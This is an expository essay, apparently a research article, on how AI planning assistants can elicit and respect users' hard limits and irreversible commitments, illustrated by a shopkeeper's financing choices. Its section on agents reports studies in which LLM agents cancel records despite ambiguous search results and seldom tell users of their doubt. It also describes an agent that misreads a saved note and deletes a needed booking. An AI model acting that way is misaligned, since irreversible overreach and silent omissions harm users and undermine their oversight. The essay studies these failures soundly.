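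They also cite research finding that people who don't need to borrow are especially averse to debt, but people who have to be in debt anyway prefer to borrow more to keep their assets. Similarly, if the shopkeeper once pledged the house for a small loan, a second, larger loan might trouble her much less, although it would add to the risk. A system that shows her only plans that break her limit puts her in the same situation, and her choice among them is poor evidence that she has given up the limit.

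### Features that buyers said they would reject

Most of the harms in these experiments were matters of public policy, but market researchers have asked about limits on things that people choose for themselves. In conjoint analysis, respondents compare products described by several features, and the researcher works out how much each feature matters to them. Because the interviews are long, some programs first have respondents mark which versions of a feature are "completely unacceptable" and then leave those versions out of the remaining questions.

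Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988) found that a significant fraction of respondents did not always reject products with a feature they had called "unacceptable" when they later judged whole products. These respondents treated the feature as a serious drawback that other features could outweigh. The researchers predicted respondents' first choices about equally well whether they treated the feature as ruling the product out or merely as the worst version available.

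Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992), in *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, compared ways of using the answers. One model eliminated every product with an unacceptable feature. Another gave the feature a very low but finite value, and predicted choices better. This second model predicted only as well as one that didn't use the answers, but it needed about 30 per cent fewer comparisons from each respondent. So the answers contained useful information about what people disliked, even though they were not reliable as absolute limits.

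The program in that study came from Sawtooth Software, whose staff later advised against asking the question. Orme and Johnson (1996), in *Staying out of Trouble with ACA*, write that respondents are "too willing to discard levels" as totally unacceptable. They recommend that researchers who still use the question include some test choices to find out how much weight to give the answers.

Evidence from real decisions is more favourable to stated limits. Srinivasan (1988) asked 54 business students which features of a job they would reject no matter how attractive the rest of the offer was. Several months later, none had accepted a job with a feature they had ruled out. In Bucklin and Srinivasan's (1991) coffee study, less than 1 per cent of the volume went to brands the buyer had called totally unacceptable. The wording may explain part of the difference, since respondents in some surveys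 must confirm each refusal before it is accepted. The students may also have avoided applying for jobs they had ruled out, in which case few had to turn down a tempting offer.

Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, proposed a model in which people can exceed their stated limits, but with a penalty. If a traveller says she would pay at most 100 euros for a whale-watching trip, she can still choose one at 120 euros in the model, which subtracts a penalty for every euro above 100. *Should all choices count* (2009) applied the model to 419 tourists who had come to see mountain gorillas in Rwanda, some of whom chose treks priced above their stated maximum. The researchers accepted choices slightly over the limit and overruled those far over it. With a 50 per cent tolerance, for example, someone with a stated maximum of 100 euros who chose a 200-euro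 trip would count as staying at home. This editing appreciably changed the estimates of what visitors would pay. It also assumed that when a choice is far over a stated limit, the choice is wrong rather than the limit.

### Four things "never" can mean

A user who says "never" could be refusing on principle, expressing a strong dislike, describing the kind of person she is, or stating a rule to which she has not yet imagined an exception. The shopkeeper could mean any of these, and a few questions can help the assistant tell which.

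*What's bad is easy* singles out refusals in principle, which persist even when the risk or cost becomes very small. Suppose the system asks a user, "If the chance of losing the house were one in ten million, would you sign it over as security?" If she still says no, she is probably objecting to the act of pledging, perhaps because her parents left her the house and she promised to keep it free of debt. The system should treat her refusal as a filter on the act and reject any plan that pledges the house. It has no reason to ask again each time a lender offers a better rate.

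If she answers, "One in ten million? Of course, I take bigger risks than that every time I light the gas," she strongly dislikes the idea of losing the house. The system should then find out how much risk she would take for different gains. If the risk she accepts rises steadily with the gain, a penalty fits her best, but if it stops rising at some point, she has a cap on the risk she will accept.

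Her limit may also express who she is. Suppose she says, "We don't borrow in my family." Taken literally, this rules out the bank loan and the small unsecured loan for the market unit, but not the arcade, where the landlord pays for the fittings. If he recovers the cost through the rent, she would be repaying him as she would a bank. If she is happy with that, she objects more to being a borrower than to owing money. The system should respect this, because she has to live with her choice, but it should also tell her that the lease could leave her owing more than the unsecured loan would. The experiments offer little help in recognising such limits, because people who refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, or voters reluctant to give a dollar to the other party, could be expressing an identity or following an ordinary moral rule.

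The system can find out whether a user has failed to imagine exceptions by asking for one. The shopkeeper has already exempted her father's care. Baron and Leshner's participants mostly found exceptions of the same kind as the harm, so the system could ask whether she would pledge the house to keep it. Suppose the shop has failed and an unsecured lender is about to force the sale of her house. A new loan secured on the house, with payments she can afford, might be the only way to stay in it. Her rule against giving any lender a claim on the house would forbid that loan. She may want to add the exception, or she may decide that an exception for emergencies would tempt her to treat lesser problems as emergencies.

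In practice these meanings overlap, and a person may not know which applies to her until someone asks. Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, also found that people with protected values expected to feel guiltier about trading them for money, and that offering more money did less to relieve the guilt. If the shopkeeper would feel guilty for years about having risked the house, even if she never lost it, that guilt is a harm of plan A that the earlier calculations left out.

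### Harms that fall on other people

Some of the shopkeeper's decisions would harm other people, and her own willingness to accept the harm counts for less in those cases. She can refuse a harm on someone else's behalf without anyone's approval, for example by turning down the arcade because its opening hours would keep her from her father. But she needs some authority to accept one for them.

Her brother is an adult who can decide for himself. If the arcade's hours would move one of her care days to him, she cannot accept that on his behalf, and the system should ask whether he has agreed. The same applies to her father while he is able to decide, particularly if he lives in the house she might stake. If he can no longer decide and she is legally responsible for his affairs, she may accept some risks for him, but they should serve his interests. For example, she could agree to an operation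 that will probably let him walk again, but her belief in the shop would not justify spending his savings on its fittings.

No user can authorise certain harms. If a market unit is cheap because its wiring is dangerous, the shopkeeper can't accept that risk on behalf of her customers, who know nothing about it. The system should leave that unit out unless she has the wiring repaired, even if none of her stated limits exclude it. The developer's rules matter more here than they did for her house, because they exist largely to protect people who are not in the conversation.

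Requiring consent from everyone affected would go too far. Her shop may take customers from the grocer across the road, and her delivery van will put pedestrians at a very small risk. If each of them could object, she could never open, just as a filter on outcomes ruled out every plan. Law and custom allow people to compete fairly and drive with care, so she can accept these effects without asking. The hard cases lie in between, such as an employee who agrees to work alone in the evening but may do so only because he needs the job.

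People tend to give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow. One of Baron and Leshner's dilemmas concerned a vaccine that would save 1,000 children from an epidemic and kill 100 others. Across the dilemmas, participants with more protected values tolerated less harm from acting, even though the harm from doing nothing stayed the same. Suppose the shopkeeper employs four people and says that she will never dismiss anyone. If trade falls and the shop can afford only three, all four may lose their jobs by the summer if she keeps them all. She may still refuse to choose one to dismiss. But the system should tell her how her refusal is likely to harm the other three, because she may have thought only about the person she would have to dismiss.

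People can also be too ready to bear harm themselves. Berman and Kupor cite an experiment by Crockett and colleagues (2014) in which people preferred harming themselves to harming others. Someone who cares for her father three days a week may offer to open the shop on the other four without considering the harm to her health. If the system asks only what must not happen, she may mention her father, her brother and her staff and leave herself out, so it can ask separately what must not happen to her.

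### When the limit and the choice disagree

One reading of the evidence is that people overstate their limits and an adviser should probe them. Baron and Leshner's results support this reading, and so do Poliquin's. In Poliquin's sample of 76 adults, participants gave up 17 per cent of their protected values when they had to accept or reject specific trades. Those who had said "never" contradicted themselves more often than those who had said the action could be justified. If this reading is right, a system that takes "never" literally will sometimes rule out a plan the user would have welcomed.

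The other reading is that the later choice is the mistake. Baron and Leshner warn against judging values by behaviour. Someone who cares about endangered species may still buy products whose manufacture pollutes those species' habitat, then regret the purchase on noticing this, but keep the value. The business students kept to their limits when they chose real jobs, while many of the violations occurred in surveys, where a careless choice has no consequences. In the rainforest experiment, many people became willing to fell another acre after seeing only a different pair of options, without learning anything new about forests or water.

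How a person came to change her answer is therefore better evidence about her limit than the change itself. If the shopkeeper names an exception, thinks about it and still wants it a few days later, her original limit was probably too broad. If she agrees to plan A late in the evening because the bank's offer expires at midnight, the system should treat the choice as suspect. It should do the same if she had to choose between two plans that both break her limit.

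The two errors also have different consequences. With the earlier invented figures, wrongly keeping the limit costs her £40,000 over five years, the difference between plans A and B. Wrongly dropping it adds almost two percentage points to her chance of losing the house. If £40,000 would change her life and she could bear to rent a flat, that risk might be worth taking, but the system should keep the limit until she says so herself.

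It should also probe in both directions, which the experiments did not do. After asking, "Can you think of anything that would make it right to stake the house?" it can ask, "If you did stake it and the shop failed, what would you wish you had done?" One round of these questions is enough. The students in the first experiment kept about nine in ten of their refusals after looking for exceptions, and a user's refusal can be taken as her answer if she keeps it after doing the same.

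## Commitments that cannot be undone

The cap on risk rules out the bank loan, but it does not settle whether the shopkeeper should sign the five-year lease on the arcade. Signing would harm nobody, yet it would immediately leave her with far fewer choices.

Her arrangement with her brother also restricts her, but it is a standing commitment already in force, so the system takes it as given. The lease is still an offer. If she signs it, it will become a standing commitment too, and the system will have to work around it when advising her next year. Some standing commitments are easy to end. Her brother might readily release her from her Thursdays, but the landlord has no reason to forgo the rent.

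She can reverse most of her other steps at some cost. If she pays £600 for a painted sign and then renames the shop, she loses £600 but can order another sign. If an assistant warned her about every such step, she would soon stop reading the warnings, including the one about the lease.

### What it takes to go back

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on AI agents that revise their work as they go, calls an action irreversible if no further action can make up for it, or if doing so would be prohibitively expensive. Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on who has to pay it, which is why a large chain could leave the arcade but the shopkeeper could not.

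For the purpose of advice, a step is irreversible for a person if she can't get back to where she started within a given period without giving up more than she is willing to. Any situation that she would accept as being back where she started counts.

Suppose the landlord agrees to release the shopkeeper from the lease early for nine months' rent, or £13,500. She has only £5,000 to spare, so the lease is still irreversible for her.

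Whether she is bound by the lease also depends on the period considered. She cannot leave within one year, but after six years the lease will have ended by itself. Its end frees her but does not put her back where she was, because she has spent the rent and is five years older.

The user decides what counts as "the same". If she sold her house for £300,000 and bought the one next door for the same price, a lender would see no change, but her father might feel that he had lost the garden he planted.

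Her options after signing the lease should be compared with the options she would still have if she did not sign. Comparing them with her past options would attribute to the lease changes that would have happened anyway. For example, her old employer may stop hiring next spring whether or not she signs.

### What waiting is worth

When someone can postpone a step but cannot undo it, there may be a reason to wait even if the step looks profitable today. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in a paper on investment the same year, put a value on this reason. In the kind of case they considered, the owners of a valley can preserve it now and still develop it next year, but if they develop it now, they cannot restore it next year.

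In the shopkeeper's version, she is considering a smaller lease than the arcade's, on a corner unit. A bad year there would hurt her but wouldn't break any of her limits. The council is about to decide whether to move the bus stop outside. Using invented figures again, she gains £10,000 from the lease if the stop stays and loses £8,000 if it goes. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it stays. The expected value of signing today is 0.6 × £10,000 − 0.4 × £8,000 = £2,800, so on a plain comparison of costs and benefits she should sign.

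If she waits three months for the council's decision, she loses 1 in trade. She will then sign only if the council keeps the stop, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5, which is 2.2 more than signing today.

Only part of that 5 comes from the council's news. If she waited and then had to sign without hearing the decision, she would get 2.8 − 1 = 1.8. The news is therefore worth 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 to someone who has already waited, which equals the loss it lets her avoid, 0.4 × 8.

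Economists have called both numbers an option value, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes them. The 3.2 is the "quasi-option value" of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann, which measures what learning is worth once one has postponed the decision. The 2.2 is the option value of Dixit and Pindyck, who treated investments like financial options, and it measures the net gain from postponing. An adviser who quoted the 3.2 as the gain from waiting would overstate that gain by the 1 lost by waiting.

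In Traeger's model, irreversibility is a restriction on a later choice. Let *x*₁ be 1 if she signs now and 0 if she waits, and let *x*₂ be 1 if she is committed after the news and 0 if she is not. If *x*₁ = 1, then *x*₂ must also be 1. Without that restriction, she could sign today and cancel for free if the bus stop were removed. Her expected payoff would be 6, and she would have no reason to wait.

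A break clause would make the commitment partly reversible. If she could leave for 2.5 after bad news, signing today would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 5, the same as waiting. If leaving would cost less than that, she should sign now. An adviser can use this figure when she negotiates, as a rough limit on what she should agree to pay to leave.

The case for waiting also depends on her other estimates. She should sign at once if the delay would cost more than 3.2, or if she is more than 87.5 per cent sure that the stop will stay. If her only news were a rumour from a councillor, it would have to be right about 76 per cent of the time to justify the wait. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some standard conclusions change when a person can commit partially. She might be able to rent half of the corner unit, or a stall in front of it.

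None of this arithmetic should decide the arcade lease on its original terms, because a limit against ruin comes first.

### Measures that need no questions

The AI safety researchers who studied side effects looked for a measure that would work without asking the user. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposed one that compares the agent's situation after an action, *s*ₜ, with the situation *s*′ that would have followed if it had done nothing:

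*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σₛ max(*R*(*s*′; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

Here *S* is the set of all possible situations, and *R*(*x*; *s*) is higher the sooner the agent can get from *x* to *s*. The sum counts only losses, so opening new possibilities carries no penalty.

The paper itself lists several weaknesses in the measure. It does not penalise damage that would also have happened if the system had done nothing, which is a problem for a driverless car, because one that does nothing runs off the road. It counts how long it takes to return to an earlier situation but not how much it costs, so a tenant who could buy her way out tomorrow for £90,000 would appear barely committed. It also gives every situation the same weight, although people care far more about being able to return to some than to others.

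Attainable utility preservation replaces situations with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task, and the agent pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the method with values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the most the agent could achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. With *a*₀ as the baseline action, usually doing nothing, the penalty is

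Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

and the agent subtracts a multiple of it from its reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals made agents cautious and still effective in small grid-like test worlds. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains this by saying that an agent that can still pursue arbitrary goals can often still pursue the right one, whatever it turns out to be.

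However, the formula measures changes in the agent's abilities, which can differ from changes in the user's. If an assistant signed the shopkeeper's lease for her, it could still search, write and book as before. Unless one of its auxiliary goals concerned her money, the penalty would be close to zero even though she owed £90,000. The formula also counts only the size of a change, so it penalises the agent as much for gaining an ability as for losing one.

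Reversibility-aware reinforcement learning relies on experience instead. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, a program learns to predict whether the move from *s* to *s̃* is more likely than the move back. One can write its estimate as

ψ(*s*, *s̃*) = P(*s* comes before *s̃*, given that both occur within *w* steps)

and have the agent avoid the move when ψ exceeds a threshold β. A dropped glass is always whole first and broken afterwards, so ψ is close to 1. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that a fixed window *w* hides longer ways back, and that one threshold for every kind of situation is too blunt. With a window of one year, for instance, a five-year lease would look permanent. The method also learns what usually happens, which is different from what could happen. People rarely move back to a town they have left, though most of them could.

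### Whether agents notice

These measures came from work on robots and simple games, but language-model agents now delete files and cancel bookings. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action early in a task can leave an agent few ways to correct what follows.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents short requests, such as cancelling a named passenger's flight reservation, and a tool whose effect they could not undo. In some runs, the search results gave a total of two matching reservations but listed only one. Across 36 agents from many vendors, the agents went ahead in 54 per cent of these runs, compared with 20 per cent when the search listed both reservations. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always looked at the second reservation and never cancelled.

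In a smaller test, the researchers made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents, stated this in the tool's description and added a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back now acted more often. That is sensible if they also tell the user about the doubt while the record can still be restored, because a customer who doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight has no reason to ask for it to be restored. But of the 12 agents that acted despite the second record, 11 mentioned it in at most half of those runs.

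In that test, the agents could read in the tool's description whether the action was reversible. Often there is no such label, because circumstances make the step final. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two appointments that looked like duplicates. Users can usually rebook an appointment, but one of these was for the user's dependant and was the last at the centre before an enrolment deadline. In all ten runs without saved notes, the agent checked and left the booking alone. In ten other runs, it had a note from an unrelated chore. The user had told it not to ask before deleting a scheduled job, and the agent had recorded this as a general wish to skip confirmation of irreversible actions. It made the unsafe choice in all ten of these runs.

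This scenario shows why a fixed list of dangerous tools is not enough, though a single scenario with one model can't show how common the mistake is. The same command cancels the first of five free slots and the last one. The information that distinguishes the two cases is in a calendar, or known only to the user.

### Hard cases

Waiting can close options, even though it is the usual advice when a step is irreversible. Someone else may take the corner unit while the shopkeeper waits for the council. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 1, which falls below the 2.8 from signing today once *q* passes about 37 per cent. Climate policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because money spent on new power stations is hard to recover and an ice sheet that melts during a delay is hard to restore. A system that treats "decide later" as the safe default overlooks the options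 that waiting can close.

A person can also lose an option without ever making a single decision to give it up. Suppose the shopkeeper's old employer will take her back at any time in the next year. She rents the market unit by the quarter, and each renewal binds her for only three months. By the fourth renewal, the year is over and she can no longer return to her old job. Each renewal was easy to reverse, so a system that checked them one at a time would have approved them all. Cancellation fees can add up in the same way. If she can cancel any supplier's contract for £400 but could not find more than £3,000 in total, she can no longer afford to cancel all her contracts once she signs the eighth.

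The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called something like this "drifting" in her essay *Big Decisions* (2006). A person who drifts makes a large change in her life through small steps and may realise only later that she has made it. One remedy is for the system to compare her position, at fixed dates, with where she began as well as with where she was a month earlier.

Ullmann-Margalit was mainly interested in choices that change the person who makes them, such as marrying or emigrating. Someone who moves back after 20 years abroad may return to her old street and even her old job without undoing the choice, because she no longer wants the same things. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that the usual way of deciding does not work for such choices. A person without children cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, so she cannot give it a value in advance.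 Paul also imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and say they would never go back, but they now have a vampire's tastes, so it is hard to know how much a human should rely on their recommendation.

One reply is that statistics can stand in for experience. If most people like her were content ten years after emigrating, that is some reason to go. This is fair for many decisions, though it leaves open whether she should judge by the values she has now or those she will have later. Statistics also don't support the argument for waiting. The shopkeeper gained by waiting because the council's decision would arrive whether or not she signed. Someone who can learn what emigration is like only by emigrating learns nothing about it by waiting. In the lease example, waiting without learning anything was worth 1.8, compared with 2.8 for signing at once.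 A trial may help, such as six months in the new country, but some choices, such as having a child, don't allow one. Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become, a question the system can raise but cannot answer by calculation.

Promises raise a different difficulty, because people value them for being binding. The shopkeeper's brother took a job with fixed hours because he could count on the three days she had promised. The landlord offers to pay for the fittings because a tenant who can't leave will repay him through the rent. If he lets her leave early, he may ask her to buy her own shelves. A couple who agreed to renew their marriage every three months would keep their options open but lose most of what they wanted from it. An adviser who counted each closed option as a loss would advise against the promise, the lease and an ordinary marriage. Whether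 a promise should still bind someone who has changed her mind is a separate question, but before she makes it, the system should count what she gains from being unable to back out.

### Wanting a way out

People also misjudge how being able to change a decision will affect them. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to develop photographs, then had each give up one of two favourite prints. Some had several days to change their minds, while others had to make a final choice. Students who only predicted their feelings expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Among students who actually chose, those who could not change their choice came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than those who could (*p* = .03). The difference persisted, though more weakly, after the swapping period ended.

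In a second experiment, the researchers let people choose between the posters they had ranked third and fourth out of nine. People learned whether they could exchange their poster only after choosing, so the exchange rule could not have made anybody choose more carefully. Those who had to keep their poster moved it up the ranking by about 0.7 places, while those who could exchange it within a month did not move it (*p* = .05). Yet 66 per cent of 89 other students who read a description of both versions wanted the one with the exchange. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people make the best of what they cannot change, but keep looking for faults in what they might still return.

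They also cite the psychologist David Myers, who suggested that a marriage people can leave may be harder to settle into. After divorce became easier in America, average satisfaction fell among couples who stayed married, even though the departure of the unhappiest couples should have raised it. The decline could have many other causes.

The experiments had only 12 to 15 people in each group that lived with its choices, and the worst outcome was a slightly disappointing picture. Gilbert and Ebert accept that a way out is valuable when the chance of a dreadful mistake is large, as with a job or a spouse one hardly knows. The arcade lease is such a case. But the results weaken the idea that a user should always pay for flexibility, especially on small purchases she would probably keep anyway.

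Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, measured how much money people would give up to keep their options open. Participants had 100 clicks to spend in a computer game with three rooms. Each click inside a room earned a few cents, and moving to another room used up a click. In one version, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere and vanished after 15 clicks without a visit. In the first experiment, players changed rooms about 17 times when doors could vanish and about 7 times when they could not. Players whose doors could vanish earned 14 per cent less than they could have by staying in one room throughout, compared with 8 per cent less for players whose doors stayed open. All three rooms paid the same on average, and in a later experiment the difference persisted even when players were told this.

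In the last experiment, the most relevant to reversibility, some players could bring back a vanished door with one free click. They still changed rooms about 10 times, compared with 6 for players whose doors never vanished and 13 for those who lost doors for good. The difference between 10 and 13 could be due to chance. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were avoiding the sight of a loss more than they were protecting their future choices.

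In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) repeated the game with 63 students and argued that this behaviour is not simply irrational. They told players that the slot machines in one casino paid less the longer they stayed, those in another paid more, and those in a third paid the same. In fact, payments followed the same pattern in all three. When players expected payments to stay the same, the threat of losing a room raised the number of moves from 5.5 to 8.9. The effect was much larger when they expected payments to fall, which is when a person would need somewhere else to go. They also report an earlier study in which people gave up poor options more willingly when they could easily tell which were poor.

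The shopkeeper can use the same distinction. A shop usually does better as it gains regular customers, so keeping up her contacts at the old firm takes time away from the business. But if she expects the arcade to lose visitors year after year, those contacts are worth the effort.

### Telling the cases apart in conversation

A few questions can place a decision among these cases. The system needs only those whose answers could change its advice.

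| Question | What the answer settles |
|---|---|
| Have you already agreed to this? | Whether it is a standing commitment or a new step. If it is a commitment, the system can ask who could release her. |
| If it went badly after six months, what would you do, and what would that cost? | Whether the step is costly or irreversible for her. "I'd lose the deposit" and "I don't know" are very different answers. |
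| What could you not get back, even with the money? | What she counts as the same situation. |
| What will you know in three months that you don't know now? | Whether waiting has any value apart from the delay. |
| Will the offer still be there, and what else might have gone by then? | Whether waiting is an irreversible step too. |
| What have you already given up for this since you began? | Whether small steps have added up. |
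| Is anyone relying on your not being able to leave? | Whether an exit would destroy part of the benefit. |
| Might you want different things afterwards? | Whether her present wishes are enough to judge the result. |

For the corner unit, the second and fourth questions matter most, and the shopkeeper could answer both in a minute. For the arcade, the system should press her on the second question. If she can only say that the shop will do well, she has not yet described a way out, and the system can suggest that she ask the landlord what he would charge to end the lease after a year. If he refuses, she will know before signing that the lease has no exit.

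## Ways of putting the question

A system can ask the shopkeeper to explain in her own words how she would get out of the lease. It could also give her a checklist, show her invented plans and see which she rejects, or draft her limit and ask her to correct it. Each format brings out different limits and fails in a different way.

### From memory or from a list

An open question, such as "What must not happen?", needs the least preparation and can draw out an answer that no designer foresaw. The shopkeeper might say that she can't give up the three days a week she spends with her father, which few lenders' forms have a box for.

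A user can only name the limits that come to mind, and she may be least likely to mention the rules she never breaks. When Lee and colleagues asked six professionals to plan a task from their own work, all six, including one with 32 years in construction management, had trouble recalling their rules because they had followed many of them so often that they did so on "autopilot".

Open answers can also be stricter than the person's real view. A participant in the experiment by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The participant had probably listed only the most familiar endings. If the shopkeeper says "no debts", she may mean bank loans, not the 30 days her suppliers give her to pay.

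A checklist lets her recognize her limits instead of having to recall them, with a question such as "Which of these would you refuse outright: a charge on your house, a personal guarantee, a lease longer than two years, or a loan from a relative?" She may never have heard of a personal guarantee, so an open question would not have brought it up. Five of the six professionals wanted templates that filled in common rules for them. But a list covers only what its author thought of. A bank's list might cover debt thoroughly and leave out her family. Ticking a box is also easy, and people tick "unacceptable" too readily, as the conjoint surveys showed, so it is best to follow each tick with one more question about that item.

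### "Must" and "should"

A system can collect wishes of every kind and then ask, "Which of these must a plan satisfy, and which would you give up for a better plan?" The user's answer shows how strict each wish is, which a plain list does not.

People find it hard to express strictness as a number. *VeriPlan* (2025), an earlier planning system from the group behind U-Define, gave every rule a percentage slider. Four of its 12 test users did not know what the percentages did. One user set a rule to 70 per cent to show that it was negotiable, but the software drew a weighted sample of the rules before each check, so a lower setting made it more likely to skip the rule. Even so, users rated the system less useful without the slider (*p* = .047), which suggests that they wanted some way to say how firm a rule was.

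U-Define replaced the slider with two labels, "hard" and "soft". The user types a limit in ordinary words and chooses a label for it. If the limit is hard, a language model translates it into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or before something else. "I never pledge the house" becomes G ¬*pledge*, where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The system then translates the formula back into English, and the user either approves the result or deletes it and tries again.

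The second translation matters because a formula can require more than the user meant. Suppose the shopkeeper writes, "I won't sign the arcade lease until the landlord agrees to an early exit." The obvious formula is ¬*sign* U *agree*, where U means "until" but also requires the second event to happen eventually. The formula would rule out the market unit, because the landlord never agrees to anything in that plan. If the English version reads, "You do not sign until the landlord agrees, and he does agree," she may notice the mistake.

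When the user asks for a plan, a language model drafts three. A model checker, a program that inspects every state a plan can reach, lists the hard rules that each plan breaks. Another language model gives each plan one to five stars for how well it meets the soft wishes and explains its rating. The user then picks a plan, revises the rules and asks for a new version.

U-Define lists the plans that break the fewest hard rules first but keeps the rest. A plan that pledged the house and broke no other rule would therefore appear above one that broke two rules about opening hours. That ranking may be acceptable for planning a dinner party. For the shopkeeper, the system should reject the plan that pledges the house, or at least show the broken rule before the plan. Two of the professionals asked to see violations first.

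Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who each planned a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Everyone used four versions in random order: hard and soft rules, soft rules only, hard rules only, and no rules. People rated the version with both kinds of rule as more useful than the one with no rules (*p* = .0003) and were more satisfied with it. They also preferred it to the version with hard rules only, where each check took about three minutes and they experimented less.

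The comparison with soft rules alone matters most here because it isolates what the hard label adds. The two versions did not differ significantly in usefulness, satisfaction, usability or the perceived quality of the plans, but people needed fewer rounds of correction with the full version (*p* = .0176). A study of 12 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so the lack of a significant difference on the other measures does not prove that the label is useless. Still, much of the full version's benefit over the version with no rules may come from being able to list one's wishes and see them checked.

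Five of the 12 users changed a wish from soft to hard after seeing a plan that did not satisfy it. They may have discovered a real limit, or they may have used "hard" to get the system to give the wish more weight, as six users of *VeriPlan* did when they raised the slider for rules that the model kept missing. One question can distinguish the two cases: "If every plan broke this rule, would you rather have no plan at all?" The shopkeeper would say yes about her rule against pledging her house, while someone who wants a beach on the second day of a holiday would probably say no.

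The six professionals relied mainly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules could not be expressed in the logic, such as a budget of $3,500, which requires addition. The shopkeeper's cap of 0.5 per cent until the end of 2031 would have the same problem, because a rule about the order of events cannot add up risks. The system also missed meanings shared within a profession, taking "one year" to mean twelve months when a university administrator meant the nine-month academic year.

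### Noticing what she rejects

A person can reveal a limit without stating it, by turning down every option that breaks it. Market researchers use a survey method called adaptive choice-based conjoint to find such patterns and ask respondents about them. Sawtooth Software's *Sections and Flow for Adaptive CBC Surveys* describes the procedure, which could work for shop plans as follows.

1. The shopkeeper puts together her preferred plan from a menu of loans, rents, lease lengths and opening hours. The software uses it to invent other plans that are mostly similar.
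2. She sees about four of these plans on each screen and marks each one "a possibility" or "not a possibility".
3. After three screens, the software checks whether she has avoided any feature every time. If she has rejected all the plans that use the house as security, it asks whether that feature is unacceptable. She can confirm only one such rule at a time.
4. If she confirms it, no later plan contains the feature. After more screens, the software looks for further patterns, including features that every acceptable plan has had, and asks whether those are "must-haves".
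5. The remaining possibilities compete in groups of three until one plan wins.

With nine or ten features, the interview usually takes between 7 and 15 minutes. Sawtooth Software advises researchers to ask about unacceptable features at least twice before asking about must-haves, because a must-have removes more options. If the shopkeeper says a lease must be quarterly, she rules out every other lease, including a yearly one she has not considered. For prices, the software can ask whether anything above the highest price she has accepted is unacceptable.

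The confirmation question is essential because patterns also arise by chance. Suppose the plans have ten features with three versions each, and each version appears in four of the first 12 plans. If the shopkeeper decided on each plan by coin flip, any one version would have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing only in rejected plans. With 30 versions, the software would find about two that she seemed to avoid only by chance.

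The method also has a weakness that confirmation doesn't remove. Once she has called a feature unacceptable, she never sees it again, so she can't contradict herself. If she rejected every long lease because the rents were high, she would have no chance to show that she might accept one at half the rent.

*Comparing results of CBC and ACBC with real product selection* (Chapman and Alford, 2014) reports an online survey about computer accessories in which every respondent completed both an ordinary conjoint interview and an adaptive one. The two methods produced generally similar estimates, though respondents appeared more sensitive to price in the adaptive interview. The adaptive method predicted the market shares of four products with 15 to 25 per cent less error.

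This improvement is useful to a manufacturer, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a market share. It is weak evidence that the method identifies any one person's limits correctly, and a shopkeeper could lose her house if it gets hers wrong. The gain may also come from other parts of the interview, such as showing people products close to the one they designed. Sawtooth Software recommends the method for choices with about five or more features. A financing plan has that many, but few people would judge 30 invented loans before getting advice on three real ones.

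### Before or after seeing the options

Example critiquing is a lighter way to learn from reactions. The system shows a few options that fit what the user has said, and the user says what is wrong with them. If the shopkeeper says of the arcade, "Five years is too long," the system adds lease length to its list and shows her new plans. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) argue that examples help people reason about their preferences, correct inconsistent ones and see which ones the available options could satisfy.

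The choice of examples affects what people say about them. An early travel planner showed the three flights that best matched the traveller's wishes, plus the cheapest and the fastest. *Preference-Based Search Using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) describes a system that added options chosen to prompt people to state further preferences. These suggestions improved people's chance of finding their most preferred item by up to 78 per cent. In a user study from the Swiss institute EPFL, people who critiqued examples found their best option almost three times as often as people who filled in a form, with only slightly more effort.

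These results favour showing options early, but they measure whether people find what they like best. A system may need to ask for limits before it shows any options. A user who has just seen a plan that earns £100,000 has a reason to decide that a 2 per cent risk to her house is small. If she stated her limit before seeing the plan, she can recognise that she is changing her mind, and the system can detect it. *Decision Tradeoff Using Example-Critiquing and Constraint Programming* (2004) treats preferences as soft constraints that people revise in response to the available outcomes. That suits a search for a flat or a flight, but it would be dangerous when the user could lose her house, because the system would treat every attractive plan as a reason to relax her limit.

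The system can ask for limits both before and after showing plans if it treats additions and removals differently. It first asks the user the open question and records her answer. It then shows a few contrasting plans, including the cheapest and the one hardest to leave, and asks whether they bring any other limits to mind. A limit she adds at this stage can take effect at once, because a mistaken addition is easy to reverse before she signs anything. If she wants to drop an earlier limit, the system should ask what has changed.

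### Closing in on a number

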